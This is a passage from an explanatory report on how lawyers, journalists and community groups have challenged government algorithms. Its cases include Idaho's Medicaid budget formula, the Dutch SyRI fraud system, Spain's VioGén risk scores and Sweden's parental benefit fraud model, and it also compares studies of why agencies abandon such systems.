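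The greater obstacle was that the new assessment's manual was also secret. In 2021 the ACLU's lawyers asked for participants to have access to it. The department was willing, but the publisher refused. In 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the budget process "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", according to the ACLU of Idaho. The court confirmed the ruling in 2024. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to choose another assessment.

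In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Judge Winmill found that the ACLU's lawyers had unfairly accused the department of gambling on a "secret" method. The ACLU had been part of the working group that compared three possible assessments, and nobody seemed to have foreseen the problem. Still, his own 2016 ruling had dealt with a publisher who wanted to keep a test confidential, so both sides had good reason to ask about the manual before choosing an assessment.

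The judge nevertheless held the department in contempt, mainly because it had decided on its own to postpone the new system. He called its claim of substantial compliance a close call and ordered it to pay for one year of the plaintiffs' monitoring. He refused to rewrite the interim rules because he thought doing so would further delay the replacement. After 13 years on the case, he added that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise such agreements.

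In November 2024 the judge appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the two sides carry out the settlement and reports to him. Participants had a say in the choice. Members of the group Community NOW! asked for someone who would tour the state, communicate clearly with people who have different disabilities and "treat us like human beings", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). Ruby Moore, who runs a disability rights office in Georgia, agreed to their expectations and took the job. In September 2025 the department's consultants were still holding public sessions on how to choose an assessment. In January 2026 the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) described the department as "back to square one".

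The formula that a judge found unconstitutional in 2016 has remained in use, with safeguards. The frozen budgets make this tolerable for people who were in the programme before the cuts, but they help less when a newcomer's first budget was too low, because there is no earlier, higher budget to keep.

In 2022 legislators raised pay rates for home care companies, partly to go with the new system. In 2026 they voted to cut those rates by $21.8 million from July, and some justified the cut by arguing that the system, with its missing formula, had never arrived, according to News From The States. One provider warned that the cuts could force companies to close. People with protected budgets might then be unable to find anyone to provide their care.

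### The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub

Lawyers have since put what they learned from fights over benefits software into the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, an online collection of case studies, questions and guides for other advocates. A legal aid lawyer in another state may see only a client's letter announcing fewer hours, with no mention of software. The Arkansas and Idaho cases suggest what that lawyer should find out, starting with what is quickest and needs no technical knowledge:

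1. How soon must the client appeal to keep the present level of care? In Arkansas it was 10 days.
2. Does the letter give a reason specific enough for the client to answer? Ethel Jacobs got her hours back because hers did not.
3. Did the agency announce the new method before adopting it? In Arkansas this question led to a ruling that covered everyone in the programme.
4. Who at the agency can explain the software, and what data did its makers use? Idaho's answers persuaded a judge that the formula was unreliable.
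5. Can clients see the whole assessment, including its manual, and use it at a hearing? Idaho lost its replacement over this one.

The Hub's influence on later cases is hard to trace because lawyers who take an idea from a guide cite the Constitution or a statute in court, not the guide. Many disputes over a single client's hours of home care also end in hearings that no reporter attends.

De Liban went on to found TechTonic Justice, an organisation that helps low-income people fight the harm AI does to them. It publishes the account of the Arkansas campaign, which covers organising clients, working with the press and putting pressure on the legislature as well as the lawsuits.

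## Europe: welfare fraud scores and audits led by affected groups

The plaintiffs in Idaho won because a judge made the state disclose its formula. The Dutch government refused to show a court how its benefit fraud system worked, and lost largely for that reason. Campaigners in other European countries have had to work around official secrecy. In Spain, auditors and a survivors' organisation studied a police risk score from the outside, and in Sweden journalists got data on a fraud score from an agency other than the one using it. Amnesty International has turned investigations like these into a toolkit for other groups.

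### How SyRI worked

SyRI, whose Dutch name means "system risk indication", linked government records to find people who might be cheating on benefits, taxes or labour rules. It got its legal basis in 2014. To use it, a city had to form a partnership with other bodies, such as the tax authority or the benefits agency, and ask the Minister of Social Affairs to approve a project.

The partners sent their files to a data bureau, which replaced names with codes and joined the files. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts, benefits and health insurance. Software compared the joined records with a risk model, a secret set of indicators. The bureau then restored the identities of the people who matched, and analysts at the ministry's inspectorate reviewed the matches. If the analysts judged a person worth investigating, they sent the partners a "risk report",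 which could stay on file for two years.

Suppose a woman claimed benefits as a single adult while her grown son's employer still listed him at her address. The mismatch might be fraud, or the son might have moved out and forgotten to tell the payroll office. Nobody outside the government knew whether such a mismatch counted against her. She would learn of a risk report only if she asked whether one existed, which she had no reason to do.

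The government used SyRI only in what it called problem areas, which were poorer neighbourhoods, so someone who made the same mistake in a wealthy suburb would not be reported.

### The campaign and the 2020 judgment

In March 2018 a coalition took the Dutch state to court over SyRI. It included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, privacy groups, a national council of benefit claimants and two well-known writers, and the trade union federation FNV joined the case. They did not have to find someone SyRI had wrongly reported, which would have been very hard because the state did not tell people about the reports.

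FNV also worked in Rotterdam, where a SyRI project covered Bloemhof and Hillesluis, two neighbourhoods in the south of the city. The union held meetings there, and residents protested when they learned that their neighbourhoods were part of a fraud investigation. In June 2019 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that SyRI had not uncovered any new cases of fraud anywhere. The next month the mayor, Ahmed Aboutaleb, ended the Rotterdam project, citing a disagreement with the ministry over the use of data.

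On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but objected that nobody could check SyRI. The government had withheld the risk model, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour to it. The judges therefore could not test the government's assurance that the software only compared records. Residents could not trace how ordinary facts about them had led to a report, and no outsider could rule out that SyRI was selecting people by income or migration background. The court held that the SyRI law did not strike the fair balance that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires between fighting fraud and protecting private life, and declared the law not binding. The government did not appeal.

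The court found a violation because no one could check whether SyRI discriminated. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, so the coalition did not have to prove harm with evidence that only the state held. The ruling's weakness, already seen in Arkansas, is that lawmakers can pass a more careful law. The judgment also did nothing for residents already investigated because of a report.

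### What came after SyRI

The same data-sharing continued under other names. In 2022 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that the ministry had kept running a reduced version of SyRI in poor neighbourhoods after the ruling. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a new law on data processing by partnerships, which opponents call "Super SyRI". The law came into force in March 2025 and covers four standing partnerships that deal with financial crime, organised crime, unexplained wealth, and people with complex care and safety problems. It therefore does not replace SyRI's street-by-street search for benefit fraud, but it gives agencies a clear legal basis for pooling records about people whom none of them could have profiled alone.

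Rotterdam had a separate system that the SyRI case did not cover. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), the city used a machine learning model from 2017 to 2021 to help choose which of its 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The city gave the journalists its list of variables, its evaluations and its data scientists' handbook, and handed over the model after they raised the prospect of going to court. The journalists could then run the model themselves, which the judges in The Hague had not been able to do with SyRI.

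### Nine steps for a community-led audit

Few agencies hand over a working model, and the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish non-profit, designed its method for cases where they refuse. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, in *Community-led AI Audits*, start from the observation that even experienced organisers often know too little about AI to describe what is wrong with a system. Auditors, for their part, test only the problems they think of. Six of the method's nine steps come before anybody collects data:

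1. Listen to the affected group, and choose a system that matters to it and that outsiders have some chance of examining.
2. Study the system, where it operates and what people have experienced.
3. Map everyone involved, including the developers, the officials who use the system and the people it scores.
4. Find out what information the auditors can legally obtain.
5. Build an alliance with community organisations and plan the research with them.
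6. Agree on the questions, methods and timetable, and on what the results are for.
7. Collect the data, with consent.
8. Analyse it in a way the participants can follow and take part in.
9. Produce recommendations, figures or charts that the group can use to demand change.

Eticas advises auditors to decide in advance what the group will do with the findings, such as suing or lobbying, and to fit the audit's scope to that plan.

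The choice of method depends mainly on what auditors can access (step 4). If they have the code, they can read it. If they have only results, they can compare the system's predictions with what happened. If they have neither, they can interview people, collect data that individuals donate, or run experiments with volunteers. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues rank the methods by how much the community takes part. When auditors read code or query a system automatically, community members only advise and observe, so the term "community-led" fits best when the evidence comes from people's own experience.

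Eticas audited RisCanvi, the software that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, by interviewing people and testing its predictions on substitute data. Iridia, a group that defends prisoners' rights, found the people to interview, won their trust and helped conduct the interviews. Prisoners knew less about the system than anyone else. Prison staff did not know how it worked and did not feel able to contradict it.

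### The audit of VioGén

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer takes the woman's statement and fills in a questionnaire about the violence, the man and her circumstances. At the time of the audit, software turned the answers into one of five levels: "not appreciated", low, medium, high or extreme. The level determines how closely the police protect her, from occasional phone calls to constant guard. Officers can raise the level, but they keep the computer's result in about 95 percent of cases.

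Eticas first offered the ministry a confidential audit, and the ministry showed interest but did not go ahead. Eticas therefore did an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived domestic violence, and published the results in March 2022. The auditors interviewed 31 women who had been through VioGén and spoke to lawyers. They combined the interviews with the ministry's public statistics and the judiciary's reports on women killed by their partners.

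About four-fifths of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it at a police station soon after an attack, when they were frightened and exhausted, and did not understand how much depended on their answers. Eticas estimated from the statistics that only one in seven women who asked the police for protection in 2021 received it. Among the women who had been killed, those without children had tended to score lower than mothers.

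The interviewees came through a survivors' network, so the four-fifths figure is weak evidence about the hundreds of thousands of women in the system. The interviews are still useful, since only a woman herself could explain that she had answered "no" to the question about death threats because she was too scared to say yes. An auditor with the full source code would see the "no" but not the reason for it.

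The ministry defended the system in July 2024, telling *The New York Times* that VioGén had undeniably helped to reduce violence against women and that killings were so rare that they were hard to predict. By its count, repeat attacks had fallen from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent since 2007, and about 0.03 percent of 814,000 women had been killed after an assessment. But the newspaper found a judicial review of 98 killings in which 55 of the women had been placed in the two lowest risk levels.

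Those 55 deaths do not by themselves show that the scores are useless. In this invented example, the system separates women by risk reasonably well:

| Level | Women | Killed | Deaths per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two lowest levels | 90,000 | 18 | 2 |
| Medium and above | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |

In this example, women with higher scores face five times the danger, yet nearly two-thirds of those killed had low scores because most women have low scores. To judge VioGén, an auditor would need the ministry's records of how many women were at each risk level and what happened to them. The example doesn't justify the ministry's policy, though, because a low score is a poor reason to give a woman little protection if most killings happen among women with low scores.

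In January 2025 the ministry introduced a second version, VioGén 2, which abolished the "not appreciated" level, so a woman who reports violence can no longer be officially rated as being at almost no risk. This addresses one of the critics' plainest complaints, but there is no good way to separate out the audit's contribution. The ministry had revised the questionnaire several times before 2022, and women's groups, judges and the press had also put pressure on it.

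### Amnesty's toolkit

Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025), published on 9 December 2025, is a guide for civil society organisations, journalists and community groups. It draws on three years of investigations by Amnesty and its partners in countries including Denmark, Sweden, France, Serbia and the Netherlands (Amnesty International, 2025, launch statement). While Seattle's Algorithmic Equity Toolkit prepares a resident for one hearing, Amnesty's guide prepares an organisation for work that may take years, and Amnesty warns that some projects will fail.

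If an advice centre notices that lone parents keep losing their benefits for weeks while officials recheck their claims, it would begin with scoping, which means finding out whether software is involved and whether an investigation is worthwhile. Staff would read the agency's procurement notices and strategies, ask parents for copies of their letters and send freedom of information requests. Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 requests in the early stages of its welfare series. The centre would also decide with the parents what they want to change and who could change it. Amnesty tells larger organisations to let affected people decide whether a project goes ahead, and to stop if the risks to those people are too great.

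The next stage is getting documents. Amnesty supplies a template request for technical descriptions, sample inputs and outputs, impact assessments and any bias test results. It warns that agencies may reject the full template as too much work, and advises splitting it into several requests. Parents can also ask for their own files. The centre would interview parents and compare their accounts with the human rights treaties that bind the government. This would let the case continue even if the agency never released anything about the software.

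Only then comes the technical audit, and a group may skip it. Amnesty describes three situations:

| What the group has | What it can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model and its data | Run the model and test it directly | Rotterdam |
| The code, or documents describing it | Rebuild the model and try invented claimants on it | The French family benefits agency |
| Only the results | Compare the people it flagged with a random selection | Sweden |

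The guide's final stages are campaigning and formal challenges. In France, Amnesty joined 14 other organisations, led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, in asking the highest administrative court to order the benefits agency to withdraw its risk score. Litigation can be slow. Amnesty asked the New York police for records on face recognition in September 2020, sued in July 2021 and won a disclosure order in August 2022.

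Amnesty investigated Denmark's welfare algorithms without an audit. Officials at Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays most benefits, met its researchers and explained their systems but turned down a joint audit, so Amnesty worked from the interviews, the law and claimants' testimony. It found that the authority could merge government databases on claimants and their households without consent, including data that might reveal health or ethnicity. The algorithms accounted for only 30 percent of fraud investigations, and the rest came from tip-offs and other checks. Amnesty takes this as a reason to doubt that so much data is necessary. A Danish official could answer that 30 percent is a substantial share, and neither side can settle the question without figures on how many of those investigations found fraud.

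A small advice centre could do the first stages with its existing resources. It probably could not do the third, which Amnesty says requires people who know statistics and programming. The guide suggests finding a partner or campaigning without an audit. The guide is too new to have a record, so the best test of its methods is an earlier investigation.

### The Swedish parental benefit score

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, pays parents who stay home with a sick child. From 2013 it used machine learning to score applications, and a high enough score triggered an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. Lighthouse Reports sent freedom of information requests in nine countries and found the Swedish agency the least open, although Sweden has one of the oldest freedom of information laws in the world.

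The agency first refused the journalists' requests for information in October 2021 and kept refusing for three years. It would not say how many people the model had flagged. It once told the journalists that figures it had already published in its annual reports were confidential. A senior official wrote "let's hope we are done with him!" in an email, forgetting to remove a reporter from the recipients.

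In a 2018 report, ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency, concluded that the model failed on equal treatment. The agency had refused to give the journalists the data behind the report, but ISF gave it to them. The data covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The random group made the analysis possible because it showed who makes mistakes when investigations aren't targeted.

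Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published their findings in November 2024. Amnesty International (2024), which had reviewed the analysis, called for the agency to stop using the system immediately.

| People compared | Selected by the model | Wrongly flagged after a correct application | Flags that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women with men | 1.5 times as often | 1.7 times as often | 0.93 times as often |
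| Foreign with Swedish background | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| Without with with a degree | 3.3 times | More than 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Below with above median income | 3 times | More than 3 times | 1.09 times |

In the random group, women made no more mistakes than men, so mistakes do not justify the higher rate for women. The last column is more favorable to the agency, because the model was right more often when it flagged people with a foreign background than when it flagged people with a Swedish background.

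Both results can be true at once. For example, the model might score two groups of 10,000 parents, with 2,000 faulty applications in each. It flags 250 parents in the first group and is right about 125. It flags 100 in the second and is right about 42. Its flags are more reliable in the first group, where 50 percent are correct, against 42 percent in the second. But 125 of the 8,000 parents in the first group who made no mistake face an investigation, compared with 58 of the 8,000 in the second. Parents who filled in the form correctly have good reason to be dissatisfied with this model, even though an agency that counts successful investigations will be satisfied with it.

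The model would have passed the agency's own fairness test. The first stage compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people flagged, and the group fails only if its share has doubled, halved or moved by more than 30 percentage points. Men were 44 percent of the random sample, so they would have passed even if they made up just over 22 percent of the people flagged, or about three and a half women for every man. Only people with a degree failed this stage, because their share had halved, and they passed the next one.

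Lighthouse Reports also disputed the agency's main reason for secrecy, the scale of fraud. The agency estimated that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor a year on this benefit, 800 million of it to deliberate cheats. Caseworkers had checked a random sample and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2 percent of applications. The agency then classed every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, although nobody had investigated the parents' intent. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the faulty applications counted as fraud. With a threshold of four days, about 6 percent would have. The agency would not explain why it chose two days, saying the answer might help fraudsters.

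It did not dispute the analysis of the model. It replied that its models were more accurate than random checks, which may well be true. It also said that selection for an investigation is no disadvantage, since a human investigator always makes the final decision. That is hard to accept, because the journalists found that an investigation could leave parents without money they were entitled to.

The study's data was from 2017, and the model may have changed since. The journalists had no access to the model's inputs, so they could not say why it picked more women. The groups were in separate tables, so the journalists could not look at immigrant women in particular. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) objects more broadly that fairness statistics give only "the illusion of clarity" because risk profiling is inherently discriminatory. That may be right as a principle, but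 in Sweden it was the statistics that led the authorities to act.

### How the Swedish score ended

In June 2025 IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, opened an inquiry, citing the article. In its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, IMY asked the agency how it processed personal data when it selected parents for checks. The agency answered on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case in a two-page decision dated 18 November, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), because there was nothing left to inspect. It did not say whether the model had been legal.

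Amnesty's toolkit credits the inquiry with shutting the system down. The timing supports this, since the agency had used the model for 12 years and dropped it within weeks of the regulator's letter. The agency told Computer Weekly that it wanted to check the model against the EU's new AI law, and that employers now sent it data on absences, which should make its checks fairly accurate without the model. Both reasons could be genuine, and the letter may also have contributed to the decision.

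Withdrawing the model also let the agency avoid a ruling that could have bound its other systems. Försäkringskassan's March 2026 report to the government, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*, describes a risk profile, already in use for sickness benefit, that compares payments with employers' tax returns. The agency was also piloting a new profile, after an analysis suggested that 8 percent of people accounted for 80 percent of deliberate wrong payments. It reported that the pilot led to more repayment demands and police reports than its ordinary checks. Matching a claim against an employer's return is easier to defend than a score learned from past investigations, because the parent or patient can see the discrepancy and respond to it.

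The parents whom the model wrongly flagged got nothing from the closure. Sweden's Equality Ombudsman had put out a call for a suitable person to bring a discrimination case. Its submission to the government, DO (2026), explained that Swedish law penalises AI that discriminates against a group only if an individual victim comes forward. That person must realise that software may have been the cause and be willing to sue, but the welfare agency had spent years refusing to say whom its software flagged. The ombudsman asked for the power to take group cases to court without an individual victim, and opposed a proposal to widen the welfare agency's use of personal data.

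IMY has since opened an inquiry into another agency, the state employment service. *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026), an article in Kollega, which a trade union publishes for its members, reports that the inquiry began in November. It will examine how the service uses AI to decide what help jobseekers get and whether it told them.

### What data protection law gives challengers

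IMY could act without a victim coming forward because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives each country a regulator that can demand answers. American claimants have no equivalent. The cases in Arkansas and Idaho needed plaintiffs and years of litigation, whereas a newspaper article was enough to start the Swedish inquiry, though a regulator that can open an inquiry also decides when to end one.

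Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation whether it holds data about them, get a copy, and learn why it uses the data and who it shares them with. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues see these requests as a way to build a dataset that an agency will not release. If 300 parents each ask for their file, an auditor can look for what the flagged parents have in common. The requests are free and need no lawyer, but the parents who volunteer will not be typical, and governments may restrict the right where disclosure would hinder the fight against fraud.

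Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously affect them, with some exceptions. Agencies usually respond, as the Swedish one did, that a person makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that defence in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies heavily on it. VioGén's officers seem to rely on its scores in this way, since they keep the computer's result 95% of the time. In 2025, in an Austrian case about a credit check, the court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data. If a company claims trade secrecy, it has to show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's.

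All these rights depend on a person knowing that there is a system to ask about.

### A Dutch algorithm register

Algorithm registers, public lists in which agencies describe the algorithms they use, are meant to supply that knowledge. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first in 2020. The Dutch government now has a national register, which it says will help citizens, their advocates, journalists and supervisors keep a check on the government. In 2024 Rotterdam's court of auditors reviewed the city's register and could not tell whom it was supposed to inform.

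de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested one entry in the register of a Dutch city that they do not name. It described Avola, which caseworkers use to judge whether somebody qualifies for welfare. Avola applies rules that people have written out from the law. It learns nothing from past cases, so it should be among the easier systems to explain.

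The study had eight participants: four city employees, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. Six took part in three-hour workshops. They received a large printed map of everything the register disclosed about Avola, with a few additions from other public documents, and marked what was missing or unclear. The outsiders mostly added questions. They asked who had carried out the risk assessments, whether these applied to the current version of the software, and what happened after somebody reported an error.

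The researchers then traced what could happen to a claimant. Suppose the city's records contain an old address and Avola wrongly finds the claimant ineligible:

- The caseworker is supposed to catch the mistake, and the register stresses that a person decides. It cannot show how much time caseworkers have, or that they must justify in writing any departure from Avola's advice.
- The claimant complains, and the complaint goes back to the same caseworker. If the city handles complaints one at a time, nobody notices that many people have the same problem.
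- The ombudsman asks how the city tested the rules. The assessment mentions legal tests but gives no details.
- A civil society group considers suing and needs evidence of errors. The register says only that the city carried out two risk assessments, "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes", and not what they found.

The city let the researchers read one of the assessments. In answer to a question about how it measured Avola's errors, the city had written that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. One of the first questions in the Seattle questionnaire is whether anyone other than the vendor has tested the system. Even the full assessment, which the public would have to request, could not have answered that. The researchers found no sign that Avola had violated anybody's rights. They attributed the gaps to a lack of staff and expertise, and credited the city for opening its files.

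The participants were professionals who work on algorithms or complaints, and none were claimants. If they could not get anything they could act on from the register, a claimant with a refusal letter has little chance. The ombudsman's staff doubted that a fuller entry would help much. One said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and that their office wanted to know what had happened to the person. De Troya and colleagues think registers should serve ombudsmen, journalists and campaigners first, since they can use technical detail on a claimant's behalf. The city would then have to publish the assessments themselves instead of making people file freedom of information requests.

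## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the ten best-known challenges to government algorithms, nobody made amends to the people affected, even when the agency stopped using the software. The challengers used very different tools, only some of which were toolkits that other groups could reuse.

| Place | Tool | Who used it | Decision challenged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
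| Seattle | Algorithmic Equity Toolkit (2020) | Members of an ACLU coalition, in a pilot session | None on record |
| Detroit | Digital Defense Playbook (2018), later a lawsuit | Neighbourhood workshops; Robert Williams and the ACLU | Police use of face recognition |
| Oakland | Privacy commission (2016) and surveillance ordinance (2018) | Volunteer commissioners and residents | A camera network, then licence plate readers |
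| Los Angeles | Records requests, a survey and focus groups (2018) | Stop LAPD Spying Coalition | Operation LASER and PredPol |
| Allegheny County | Research workshops (from 2018) | Parents and child welfare workers | Risk scores for reported families |
| Arkansas | Lawsuits and a client guide (2017) | Home care clients and Legal Aid | Cuts in weekly hours of care |
| Idaho | Lawsuit (2012) | Disabled adults and the ACLU | Cuts in yearly care budgets |
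| Netherlands | Lawsuit (2018) | Claimants' council, privacy groups, a trade union | SyRI fraud reports |
| Spain | Community-led audit (2022) | Survivors of domestic violence and Eticas | VioGén risk levels |
| Sweden | Statistical analysis (2024) | Journalists | Fraud checks on parents |

The next table sorts the results by the levels that Pi and colleagues use. A row with "none" in all three columns belongs to their remaining level, little or nothing.

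| Place | Individuals | System | Law or policy | What lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seattle | None | None | None | The toolkit; the city expanded its cameras in 2026 |
| Detroit | $300,000 for Williams | Police kept it | Ordinance (2021), limits on arrests (2024) | The ordinance and the limits |
| Oakland | None | Network confined to port and airport | Ordinance, bans on face recognition and predictive policing | The bans and yearly reports; plate readers still run |
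| Los Angeles | None | LASER ended in 2019, PredPol in 2020 | None | No known return of the points list; a new data programme |
| Allegheny County | None | Revised in 2018, partly to suit call screeners | None | The score, still in use in October 2026 |
| Arkansas | Hours restored to some, money to a few | Algorithm ended in 2018 | Court ruling on public notice | A different algorithm since 2019 |
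| Idaho | Budgets frozen at their highest level | Judge ruled against the formula in 2016 | Better appeals, access to assessments | The frozen budgets and the old formula |
| Netherlands | None | SyRI ended in 2020 | Court declared the SyRI law not binding | A new data-sharing law since 2025 |
| Spain | None | New version in 2025, cause unclear | None | The new version |
| Sweden | None | Model ended in 2025 | None | The withdrawal; new profiles for other checks |

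Individuals gained directly from the lawsuits in Detroit, Arkansas and Idaho, where named people had sued over the liberty, hours of care or money the government had taken from them. The Dutch coalition sued in the public interest and won nothing for individuals. Johnson and colleagues found that most organisations that dropped an algorithm after using it never reviewed its past decisions, and most paid no compensation. Arkansas did pay a $460,000 settlement, but only to three people, while about 4,000 had lost hours of care.

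In Los Angeles, Arkansas, the Netherlands and Sweden, the agency stopped using the software after an official body it did not control (an inspector general, a court or a data protection authority) had examined the system or begun to. Such scrutiny is not enough on its own. Idaho kept using its formula after the judge's ruling, and Seattle's mayor expanded the cameras the day after outside auditors called the evidence for them thin.

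Abandoned systems also tend to return in another form. PredPol's maker renamed itself, and in 2023 SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, bought some of its intellectual property. Johnson and colleagues report that SoundThinking still maintains versions of the forecasting software. Laws can weaken too. In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using face recognition. Pi and colleagues report that in 2024 its voters passed a measure that lets the police adopt surveillance tools first and seek approval within a year.

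### Toolkits and the timing of wins

Most of the toolkits appeared after the results they might have helped to bring about. Seattle's appeared three years after the ordinance whose comment period it was meant to serve. The Algorithmic Ecology came out in 2020, a year after the Los Angeles police closed LASER. Amnesty's toolkit followed the Swedish withdrawal by about four months, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub gathers lessons that lawyers had already learned in Arkansas and Idaho.

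Two toolkits preceded a win. The Digital Defense Playbook came out three years before Detroit's ordinance, but no record connects its workshops to the council's vote. The link is stronger for the Arkansas client guide, which Legal Aid issued after a federal judge had ruled for Ethel Jacobs and before a state judge barred the algorithm for everyone. The lawsuits would probably have succeeded without the guide. It is more likely to have helped clients at their own hearings, where successes leave little public record.

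So most toolkits record past experience, and their value depends on whether a later group can use it. The best example of shared campaign materials preceding a win comes from a dispute over land use rather than decision software. In 2024 residents of Peculiar, Missouri, opposed a proposed $1.5 billion data centre. Pi and colleagues describe how a resident of Chesterton, Indiana, who had helped defeat a similar project, gave them her campaign materials. That October Peculiar's board removed data centres from the land uses it permits. The residents had one project to stop and a board that could stop it. People who oppose police cameras in a city with a surveillance ordinance are in a similar position, but a claimant who discovers a fraud-scoring system years after its launch is not.

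### Why agencies drop systems

Four studies have examined larger numbers of disputes. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, a report from the research group Data Justice Lab, looked for automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. In 2020 they asked researchers and civil society groups for examples and ran keyword searches. They found 61 systems and recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision:

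| Factor | Systems (of 61) |
| --- | --- |
| Officials or politicians doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |

Including some rarer factors, the entries total 147, or about 2.4 per system. The factors also influence one another, so ranking them is risky. For example, the end of LASER could fairly count under doubts about effectiveness, government review and protest, because the coalition had asked for the review that exposed the bad data.

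Thirty-one of the 61 systems were already in use when the government stopped them. Of these, 18 were stopped after a government review or legal challenge, and 17 had attracted critical media coverage. Another 18 entries are bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, mostly on face recognition. Only 12 systems were stopped during development or after a pilot, when the fewest people would have been harmed.

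Johnson and colleagues wanted to know how such decisions unfold. They built timelines of 40 campaigns to get rid of an algorithm, 16 of them outside the United States, and found that 24 had ended in abandonment. They describe six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The phases can repeat, overlap or fail to occur. Their account of Pittsburgh shows the sequence:

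1. **Discovery.** In February 2017 the city began a predictive policing pilot with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, without telling the public. Residents could learn of it only in October 2018, when the researchers published a paper.
2. **Diagnosis.** Students at the university filed records requests, which showed that nobody had meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods concerned.
3. **Dissemination.** In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, the students held online teach-ins and collected 3,600 signatures.
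4. **Dialogue.** The city replied that the pilot had ended and that it no longer used predictive policing.
5. **Decision and death.** In September 2020 the council banned predictive policing for good.

Most organisations in the study that abandoned an algorithm did so by choice, and few gave their reasons. Decisions forced by a court or regulator took much longer, often several years. Lawyers spent about 2,000 hours on the Idaho case before the settlement, and experts cost more than $40,000.

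The software's role in the organisation also affected how quickly it was withdrawn. Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that governments used on people without their knowledge. An American eating disorders charity shut down its chatbot two days after an activist posted its harmful advice. A welfare agency cannot simply switch off the program that sets everyone's hours of care, because it would immediately need another way to set them.

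### How agencies respond to a challenge

Pi and colleagues put more weight on what organisations do to resist. They started with 87 candidate disputes and kept 43 in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. One researcher coded all the cases, and two others each checked half. They group the responses into six kinds:

- **Denying responsibility.** Workday, which sells hiring software, argued that employers made the decisions, not Workday. A court rejected the argument.
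- **Denying or playing down harm.** Arkansas officials stressed that some people had gained hours. The New York police said they had no institutional relationship with the face recognition company Clearview AI, and reporters later showed otherwise.
- **Restricting who can challenge, or where.** São Paulo's metro argued that Brazil's data protection law did not apply to its face recognition cameras.
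- **Defending the algorithm.** Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called Britain's 2020 exam grading "robust". Detroit's police chief put a wrongful arrest down to "poor investigative work" rather than the software.
- **Secrecy.** Idaho called its budget formula a trade secret.
- **Concession and delay.** An agency makes exceptions for the people who sue, or agrees to a reform and takes years over it.

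Some of these responses may be justified. The Detroit officers had done poor work, and an agency is entitled to argue that its software is better than the judgement it replaced. The toolkits prepare people for some of the other responses better than others. Seattle's questionnaire helps people challenge claims about accuracy, and Amnesty's template for requesting documents helps them challenge secrecy. Worksheets are less useful against delay. The Arkansas guide's advice to appeal within 10 days is one good answer, and Idaho's frozen budgets work in the same way. Both keep the old benefit in place, so a delay costs the agency money and leaves the claimant no worse off.

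Five factors shaped the outcomes in the 43 disputes. Challengers did better when they formed a visible coalition, when they framed the problem well, when people could see the harm and trace it to someone, when the organisation had an affordable alternative, and when somebody could enforce a ruling. Pi and colleagues found that strength in one factor does not make up for weakness in another, so even a large coalition cannot replace a court that can enforce a ruling.

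Disputes ended quickly when several factors coincided. In December 2020 Stanford's hospital allocated its first Covid vaccines using an algorithm that left out doctors in training who were treating patients. They protested, and within days the hospital went back to allocating doses by human judgement. The people challenging São Paulo's cameras also had allies and publicity, but they were warning about possible harm from a system the authorities had already paid for. A judge suspended the cameras in 2022, but another court allowed them again that October.

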